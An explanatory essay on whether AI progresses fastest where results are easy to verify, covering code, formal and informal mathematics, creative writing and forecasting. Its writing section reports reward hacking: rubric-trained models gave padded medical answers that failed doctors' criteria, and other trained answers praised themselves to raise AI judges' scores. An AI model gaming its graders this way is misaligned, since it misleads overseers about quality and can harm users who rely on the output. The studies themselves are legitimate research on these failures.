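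If the share of changes that maintainers accept rises by fewer percentage points than the test score, that does not prove AI is improving more slowly at the parts of the job that tests miss. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass. If the test score rises from 40% to 80%, the share they accept rises from 20% to 40%. Both double, but the test score gains 40 points and the acceptance rate gains 20. To show that AI is improving more slowly at the untested parts, researchers would need to find that maintainers accept a shrinking share of the changes that pass.

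METR's results suggest that code quality can improve without an easy and complete check. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which suggests that developers' choices matter. Greenblatt, who worked with newer models, still found that poor judgement was a major cause of low code quality. He thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks, especially in areas where RL is difficult.

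## Mathematics, from olympiads to open problems

A proof that passes a formal proof checker is correct, while a program that passes its tests may still be wrong. If exact checking determines how fast AI advances, its fastest progress in mathematics should have been in writing proofs for a computer to check. People can also check mathematics in two looser ways, and AI has made rapid progress on work checked in those ways too.

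### Three ways to check mathematics

The quickest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with an answer key. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it easily, and a random guess has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Developers train reasoning models on large collections of such problems. But wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer, and many problems require a proof rather than a final answer.

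Models that are good at finding answers may still be poor at writing proofs. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six proof problems from that year's US olympiad (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points. The others earned less than 5%, although some did very well on contests that grade only the final answer.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, gives contestants two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. People grade the proofs, and although experts mostly agree on whether a proof works, they have to read it to decide. If each proof took 15 minutes to grade, a million proofs would take one person 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

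A computer can check a formal proof without a human reader. Mathematicians write such proofs in a language like Lean, whose core program, the kernel, tests each step against fixed logical rules. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and note that they add up to 2(m + n). In Lean, the proof also has to justify turning 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). Writing out every step is laborious, so people have written far fewer formal proofs than ordinary ones.

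### How AlphaProof trained against Lean

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is one step of a proof. Lean checks each step, then either rejects it or applies it and shows what is left. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a search program explores the most promising ones. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest those steps again.

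AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from random play.

It then needed problems to practise on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a version of Gemini translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. Translating many of them in several ways produced about 80 million training problems. The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. Nobody had to supply solutions either, so here automatic checking made up for missing data.

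If a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and ran a separate round of RL on just those. Some variants were easier, so the network could solve them and work up to the original. The Generals.io researchers did something similar when they moved the two bases closer together.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six IMO problems, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system needed two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

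### Ordinary language reaches gold first

A year later, Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems with general-purpose reasoning models, as The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The IMO's president said graders found most of Google's solutions easy to follow.

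| Contest | System | Form of proof | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 4 of 6 |
| IMO 2025 | Google and OpenAI models | Ordinary language | 5 of 6 |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | Lean | 12 of 12 |
| Putnam 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent | Lean | 12 of 12 |
| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Lean | 11 of 12 |

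Ordinary-language systems reached gold only slightly before formal ones. The start-up Harmonic announced a gold-level score for its Lean system, Aristotle, just over a week after OpenAI's announcement. Aristotle combines formal search with a component that reasons informally, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

The change from 2024 to 2025 is better evidence than the order of the announcements. In 2024 the formal approach was clearly ahead. Models that wrote proofs in ordinary language then caught up from a much lower level, although their proofs were harder to check, and Google switched to ordinary language for the 2025 contest.

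Data probably explains much of this. Language models can learn from centuries of textbooks and papers, and from online discussions of contest problems. Formal proofs are scarce because translating human proofs into a machine-checkable form takes a lot of work, as Trinh, Wu and He (2024) note in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. The difference in skill has persisted, and in *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) still describe language models as strong at informal mathematics but weak at writing proofs in Lean.

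This counts against the idea that a more exact check always means faster progress. But developers had already trained ordinary-language models on problems with known final answers, so it doesn't show that these models could have managed without checks. The companies had also put far more money into general-purpose language models than anyone had put into Lean systems.

Formal systems also improved quickly. In December 2025, AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, solved all 12 problems of the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for university students. It solved eight within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

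AI systems achieved their first perfect IMO scores in 2026. The Chinese company RedNote's language model dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also reported full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the investor Deedy Das tried the problems on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. The olympiad is now too easy to show which approach is better.

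### Learning to write proofs without Lean

Comparing final answers cannot teach a model to write a rigorous proof, and people are too slow to grade millions of attempts. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model, said that progress on such proofs required going beyond reinforcement learning with clear-cut, verifiable rewards. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had done this.

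The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish a method, with its model DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It collected about 17,500 proof problems from contests and had a model attempt them. Experts graded a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with small errors or gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then used RL to train a grader that listed a proof's faults and gave it a score, s. If the experts' score was s*, the grader's reward was

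1 − |s − s*|

Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a proof 0 can earn the full reward even if it invented an error and missed the real one. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real, and made the grader's reward depend on that judgment as well.

DeepSeek then used the grader's scores as the reward for a model that wrote proofs. As this model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and experts would have needed longer to label new examples. DeepSeek instead ran the grader many times on each proof and accepted a fault only if most of the second-level checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the experts' grades entirely.

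The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. With a lot of computing, it also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the top human score was 90.

An AI grader can still miss the same errors as the model it grades. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate a model becomes if it keeps trying until the checker approves an answer. For example, if 40% of its answers are right but 70% of the approved ones are, the gain is 30 percentage points. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks, but small when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues tested answers, not written proofs, but the same weakness could affect DeepSeek's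 method, since its proof writer started as a copy of its grader.

DeepSeek's success extends verifier's law by showing that an inexact verifier can still be useful for training, and that a developer can build one from a limited number of expert judgements. Written proofs already had Wei's first property, objective truth, and the grader made checking them fast and scalable.

But it also makes the law less useful for prediction. Someone applying the law in 2023 would have classed olympiad proofs as hard to check and expected slow progress. AI then became good enough at mathematics to do the checking, so easy checking was partly a result of progress and not just a cause of it.

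### The theorems of autumn 2026

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. It implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude.

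Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same zero, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge wrote that by the end, "Claude far outpaced me".

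Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this without months of expert guidance. Nobody has tested that claim, but Alpöge's account shows that he chose the direction and Claude supplied ideas he did not have.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in the proof is exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, since proving a subtly different statement would not establish the hypothesis. They also ran the proof through several independently written checkers in case Lean's kernel had a bug.

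None of the passages Mowshowitz quotes credits Lean with suggesting an idea, but Lean probably helped before the proof was finished. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If each had just a one in 100,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all of them were right would be about 0.03%. Alpöge and Claude would have needed Lean to find such mistakes as they assembled the proof.

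Lean also made it possible for others to trust the result so soon. A written version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish it. By comparison, Shinichi Mochizuki's proposed proof of the abc conjecture, another famous problem, was about 500 pages when he posted it in 2012, and experts were still arguing over it a decade later.

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

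Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that fixing one determines the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles where almost none can, meaning that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. If he is right, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods for many practical optimisation problems is NP-hard too.

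OpenAI released an AI-generated proof and a Lean version of it on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, concluded that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI published hundreds of results that month. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's report that most came from a single prompt, so people may have contributed little to this proof beyond posing the problem.

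The Lean version confirms the theorem, but a formal proof may not follow the same argument as the written one. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof. When the two proofs differ, Lean has not checked the explanation that people read. The mismatch also suggests that producing a Lean version can involve new problem-solving as well as translation.

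#### The invariant subspace problem

An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a part of that space, such as a line or plane through the origin, whose points all stay within it when the operator is applied. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every linear operator has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, the origin alone and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true of every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space.

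On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing a counterexample. A post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers. People could check the written argument, and Lean-style checking seems to have added certainty after the proof had been found.

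These three results therefore give only limited support to the idea that formal checking drove the discoveries. Formal checking was probably most useful in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, where the argument was too long for anyone to check by hand. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks may well have given the models much of their skill beforehand, but the companies have not published enough about their training to show how much.

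### Famous problems as benchmarks

Computers could check proofs exactly long before AI was good at mathematics. Automath, the first computer language for checking proofs, dates from 1967, and Lean dates from 2013. Rapid progress began only when companies had capable language models and were willing to spend heavily on mathematics. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that exactly six months separated the Riemann proof from OpenAI's solution of the Erdős unit distance problem, the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous open question.

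Researcher attention is therefore a strong rival explanation for the recent pace of progress, though easy checking probably attracted some of that attention. If a company solves a famous problem and publishes a formal proof, its competitors can't dispute the achievement.

On 11 September 2026, before any of these three proofs appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems, but argues that this practice harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

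For most of history, mathematicians had to understand a problem deeply to solve it, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. The Riemann proof is an exception. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Understanding is much harder to check than a proof. A good explanation lets other mathematicians use its ideas on new problems, but it may take years to find out whether it does. Mathematicians can also disagree about which of two proofs is more illuminating. If verifier's law is right, AI should improve more slowly at explaining mathematics than at proving theorems.

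The first attempts to explain the Riemann proof fit that prediction, but they are only weeks old. Rubinstein (2026) describes one in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 22 November version still rested on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Shortening the formal proof went faster. By 25 November it was down to about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed the shorter version too. A computer can count a proof's lines and check that it is still valid, but it has no comparable way to measure whether the proof has become easier to understand.

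## Writing

The quality of a short story or of an explanation of a proof is hard to check. Some parts of writing are easier to check, but a story can get all of them right and still be dull. A program can count a story's words, a fact-checker can look up the date of a battle, and an AI can usually tell whether a story includes the lighthouse the user asked for.

### What an opinion costs

Somebody has to read a piece of writing to judge it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid expert readers $75 to compare the quality of ten pairs of excerpts, each no more than 450 words long. At that price, a million comparisons would cost $7.5 million. Whole books cost far more to judge. An 80,000-word novel takes over five hours to read at 250 words a minute, so one opinion would cost about $80 at the $15 an hour that the researchers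 paid general readers.

Readers also disagree with one another. On a standard scale of agreement, 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that readers always agree. When comparing human writing with the output of ordinary chatbots, experts scored 0.41 and college-educated general readers scored 0.08. One general reader's judgment is therefore a very poor predictor of another's.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery. Smooth, clear prose can therefore appeal to general readers even if the story lacks the qualities experts look for.

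An AI judge costs much less than a person, but *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that AI judges were poor at assessing the quality of writing. The texts in each pair it tested were similar in length and had no grammatical or factual errors, which left only the quality of the writing to compare. General-purpose models picked the text that people preferred 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. The best specialised judge reached 81.8% in English. These models are now old, but the test was easier than real life in one respect, because it left out many of the pairs that divide readers most. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators trained for eight hours before scoring the texts, and a pair counted only if at least two of three evaluators agreed.

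### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, to write excerpts that each imitated one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The experts and 516 general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and the experts never judged their own work.

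In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised set of texts. They cut each author's complete works into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the events in each one, and trained the model to write the original passage from the description. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt, with the published odds ratios converted to percentages.

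| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The experts' preference reversed although writing was no easier to check. The same 28 people judged both sets of excerpts by the same procedure, and nobody scored the model's attempts during fine-tuning. The main change was the text the model learned to imitate, which suggests that the data caused the reversal. The change was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author.

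The comparison is imperfect because the first test used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors. The amount of data doesn't seem to have mattered much. Authors with more published text did not get better imitations, and GPT-4o had probably already learned from many books. The improvement came from training on the right text just before the test.

Fine-tuning may also have removed faults in the models' prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of the prompted excerpts. In *The AI Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) suggests that chatbots may write blandly because developers train them to be safe and to please users. She found that the much older GPT-2 and GPT-3 could imitate distinctive voices, such as Faulkner's, after fine-tuning. She presents her explanation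 as a hypothesis, since the old and new experiments differ in many other ways. If she is right, training on an unreliable measure of quality made the writing worse, so the lack of a good verifier would still be part of the explanation.

### More blind tests

Other blind tests have used original stories and larger audiences. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 adults to each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging. In an earlier version of the study, *Bot or not*, readers gave a story higher ratings when they believed a person had written it, and they did no better than chance at telling human stories from AI ones. The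 result may depend on which stories the researchers chose, since there were only three of each kind.

The New York Times published a quiz in March 2026 with five pairs of passages, one in each pair by a human and the other by AI. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report that more than 86,000 readers chose the AI passage 54% of the time. But the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI, Claude, had picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and that some of the human passages were not especially good.

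AI fiction can differ from human fiction even when readers fail to spot it. *StoryScope* (2026) found that a program could identify AI stories from their narrative choices, without stylistic clues. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose models now recognise AI prose as well as specialised detectors do.

### Turning opinions into rewards

Developers can still use RL for writing if they find a cheap substitute for human readers. A common method is to ask people which of two texts is better, then train a reward model to predict their choices. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a collection of 43,827 such comparisons. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) instead used pairs of original and edited passages, on the assumption that the edited one is better. The resulting reward model picked the better text 74% of the time. It helped improve AI prose, but not to anywhere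 near expert quality.

RL can exploit even small flaws in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging several scores reduces the noise but doesn't remove the bias. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, for example, training will push the model to write more.

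Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how far training can improve a model's short stories before it stops helping. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write stories of about 1,000 words, and used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. When Opus graded every story, its scores rose by 39 points out of 100 over roughly 100,000 stories. Further training made the model's output collapse into a narrow range. When Qwen3-8B graded the stories instead, training achieved only 8% of that gain before Opus's scores began to fall, even though Qwen3-8B's own scores were still rising.

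Ye and Benton then trained the small grader to reproduce Opus's full written critiques, updating it as the stories changed. This achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer critiques from Opus. A small grader can therefore greatly reduce the number of critiques needed from an expensive judge. At $7.50 each, 100,000 human critiques would cost $750,000, while a twentieth as many would cost $37,500. The experiment shows that the model learned to write stories that Opus judged to be better, but no person read them, so it doesn't show whether people would enjoy them.

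#### Rubrics

Another approach breaks quality into a rubric, a checklist that an AI judge marks item by item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on writing and medical advice. In writing, training a small model with rubrics raised its score on one benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6 and on another from 27.9 to 35.0. Two AI judges that were not given a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison.

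In medicine, the score on each question's own checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Each checklist item earned a fixed number of points, so the model could make up for missing the crucial advice by covering many easy, minor items.

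The researchers could detect the medical failure because they had the doctors' criteria, but they had no comparable judgments of the writing from human readers. The gains in writing may be real, since judges without the rubric agreed, but those judges were also AIs and may favor the same kinds of writing. It is also unclear whether RL caused the gains, because the same model scored 63.9 and 35.5 on the two writing benchmarks after only imitating example answers. In a larger version of the model, imitation did clearly better than rubric training on the second benchmark, which tests creative writing.

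Models can also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined answers from rubric training on general tasks, some of which included claims that they were correct. An AI judge had given the answers an average score of 0.83. When the researchers told a judge to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each point, the average fell to 0.42. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing flaws in a rubric before training starts, which should help with foreseeable loopholes.

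### OpenAI's priorities

Some AI companies have also given writing less attention. At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, released almost a year earlier. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that he replied, "I think we just screwed that up". According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it had "limited bandwidth".

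Writing can get worse from one model to the next while coding improves, because a company has chosen to work on coding. This is unusually direct evidence that progress depends on what a company chooses to work on. In the $81 fine-tuning runs, a little specialised training removed much of the weakness in chatbots' prose, which suggests that some of it came from neglect.

But the tasks OpenAI favoured are mostly easy to check, and this may have influenced its choice. Altman did not give that as a reason, and coding is also very profitable. His remarks can't show whether the same effort would have improved writing as much as it improved coding.

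### Slow progress or poor measurement?

Language models became good at prose before arithmetic, even though arithmetic is easier to check, so ease of checking alone does not determine the order of progress. In 2020, GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often made mistakes when multiplying two-digit numbers. Elkins cites a study in which non-expert readers were more likely to think a poem was written by a person if it came from GPT-3.5 than if it came from a famous poet. They also rated the AI poems higher on several qualities, including rhythm and beauty.

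Training data explains language models' early progress in writing much better than ease of checking does, because the models had an enormous amount of prose to imitate. Their progress in mathematics overtook their progress in writing later, once developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The claim that AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check therefore fits the more recent pace of progress in mathematics better than the order in which models acquired their first skills.

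It is harder to say how fast writing has improved since then. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran the same kind of blind test twice, two years apart. In the second test, readers rated eight stories of about 350 words, four by established fantasy authors and four by ChatGPT. Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown* reports that Lawrence judged the humans ahead in the first test but not in the second. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories in the second test. This suggests substantial progress, though on a handful of very short stories.

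*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* finds that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics scores that have levelled off did so near 100%. It attributes the difference to matters of taste, which no model can settle in advance.

A low plateau may also hide progress, as pass/fail scoring can. Suppose tastes vary so much that the better of two stories wins only 60% of readers' votes. A model that wrote the better story every time would then score 60%, and further improvement would not raise its score. The 54% in the New York Times quiz is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could reflect a small advantage that most readers noticed or a large one that many did not care about.

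### Whole novels

Most of these tests used passages that a person can read in a few minutes. Ege Erdil expected AI to automate novels early, but Elkins argues that long fiction remains difficult even though developers have trained models on thousands of novels. A good plot twist has to surprise the reader and then seem inevitable, so it depends on details planted many chapters earlier. A model that writes one word after another can produce a good page without planting those details. Her argument weakens the simplest version of the data explanation, because thousands of examples have not been enough. It also fits verifier's law, since judging a whole plot takes much longer than judging a page.

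The largest body of evidence on whole books comes from sales. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon. None of the books had a statement about whether it contained AI text. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles, but only 12.1% of early sales and 10% of the top-selling 5% of titles. On average, they sold about half as many copies as books with no detected AI text.

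AI-assisted novels' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. These novels can find buyers, but the rise does not show that they got better, because authors were also publishing many more of them. Books without AI text still earned more on average, though their lead shrank as their own earnings fell. Sales also depend on price, covers and marketing, and people may have edited the AI text heavily. Even a bestseller is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can write a novel by itself.

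## Strategy and forecasting world events

Strategic work is often considered hard to check, but the reasons vary by task. In the board game Diplomacy, it is clear who won, but players win by negotiating with people. An election forecast can be scored exactly, but only after the votes are counted. A company that enters a new market sees the result but never learns what would have happened if it had stayed out.

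### Diplomacy and Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to another player. Players therefore spend much of the game making deals in private. They then write down their moves and reveal them all at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

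A program can play millions of these games against itself and score each one correctly. In a two-player game like chess, a player with a perfect strategy can't be beaten by any opponent. Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, because copies of one program may learn habits that work only with each other, just as driving on the left works only where everyone else does it. Meta's researchers found evidence of this in 2021, in a version of the game without messages. An agent they trained purely by self-play was superhuman at a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. Messages add to the problem, because nothing in self-play would make a program use words with their English meanings.

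Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, therefore learned from people as well. It combined planning algorithms with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). Meta trained the language model on messages from human games. On each turn, Cicero predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and then looked for a plan that maximised

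expected result − λ × distance from human play

When λ is zero, this is ordinary planning, and when λ is very large, it is pure imitation. A value in between let Cicero improve on human moves while its allies could still understand its play. (The Stratego program Ataraxos used a similar pull, but towards random moves.) The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed those that made no sense or revealed too much.

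Meta entered Cicero in 40 online games against people who did not know they were playing an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's success seems to have come mostly from tactics. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and separated the tactical content of the messages from the rest. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but was poor at deceiving and persuading them. The poor deception was partly deliberate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that Meta tied Cicero's messages to the system's own plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was doing.

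Meta's other Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, played the version without messages. It went beyond human examples there, repeatedly choosing strategies that experienced players avoid, such as building Germany, traditionally a land power, into a naval one. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, adopted some of these strategies.

Since then, researchers have tried more self-play, in Richelieu, and light fine-tuning, in DipLLM. *Democratizing Diplomacy* introduces software that lets any language model play the full game without the special training that Cicero needed. None of this reduces the human time needed for practice against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues' games took over 200 hours of human players' time, or roughly eight hours each, so a million games would take more than eight million hours. Language models could replace the human players, but an AI that learned to persuade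 language models might still fail to persuade people.

### How to score a forecast

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%, the two possible scores are:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- It does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

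Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by giving their honest estimate. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25. Developers can therefore use the score directly as a training reward, as *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) does.

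A single score is very noisy, though. In this example, the exaggerator gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The honest forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 unrelated questions of this kind. Weather forecasters get that many results in a moment from stations all over the world, while someone who forecasts elections may wait years.

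### AI against superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in the 1980s and 1990s that experts' political predictions were barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better and called them superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares superforecasters with AI.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that as of this autumn the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. Even the best of these scores is far from perfect, since a forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that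 happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

AI caught up with human superforecasters at a fairly steady pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best model's Brier score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 between October 2024 and October 2025. That left it 0.017 behind superforecasters, about a year's progress, and the institute projected that AI would draw level in November 2026. By July 2026, a few months ahead of that projection, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

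However, the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, published further objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One forecaster points out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Others say that many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where AI benefits from looking up numbers quickly.

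About half of ForecastBench is designed to meet that last objection, using questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often need judgment about something new, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on them in July. But entrants can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. An AI could therefore do well on these questions by copying the market, without much judgment of its own.

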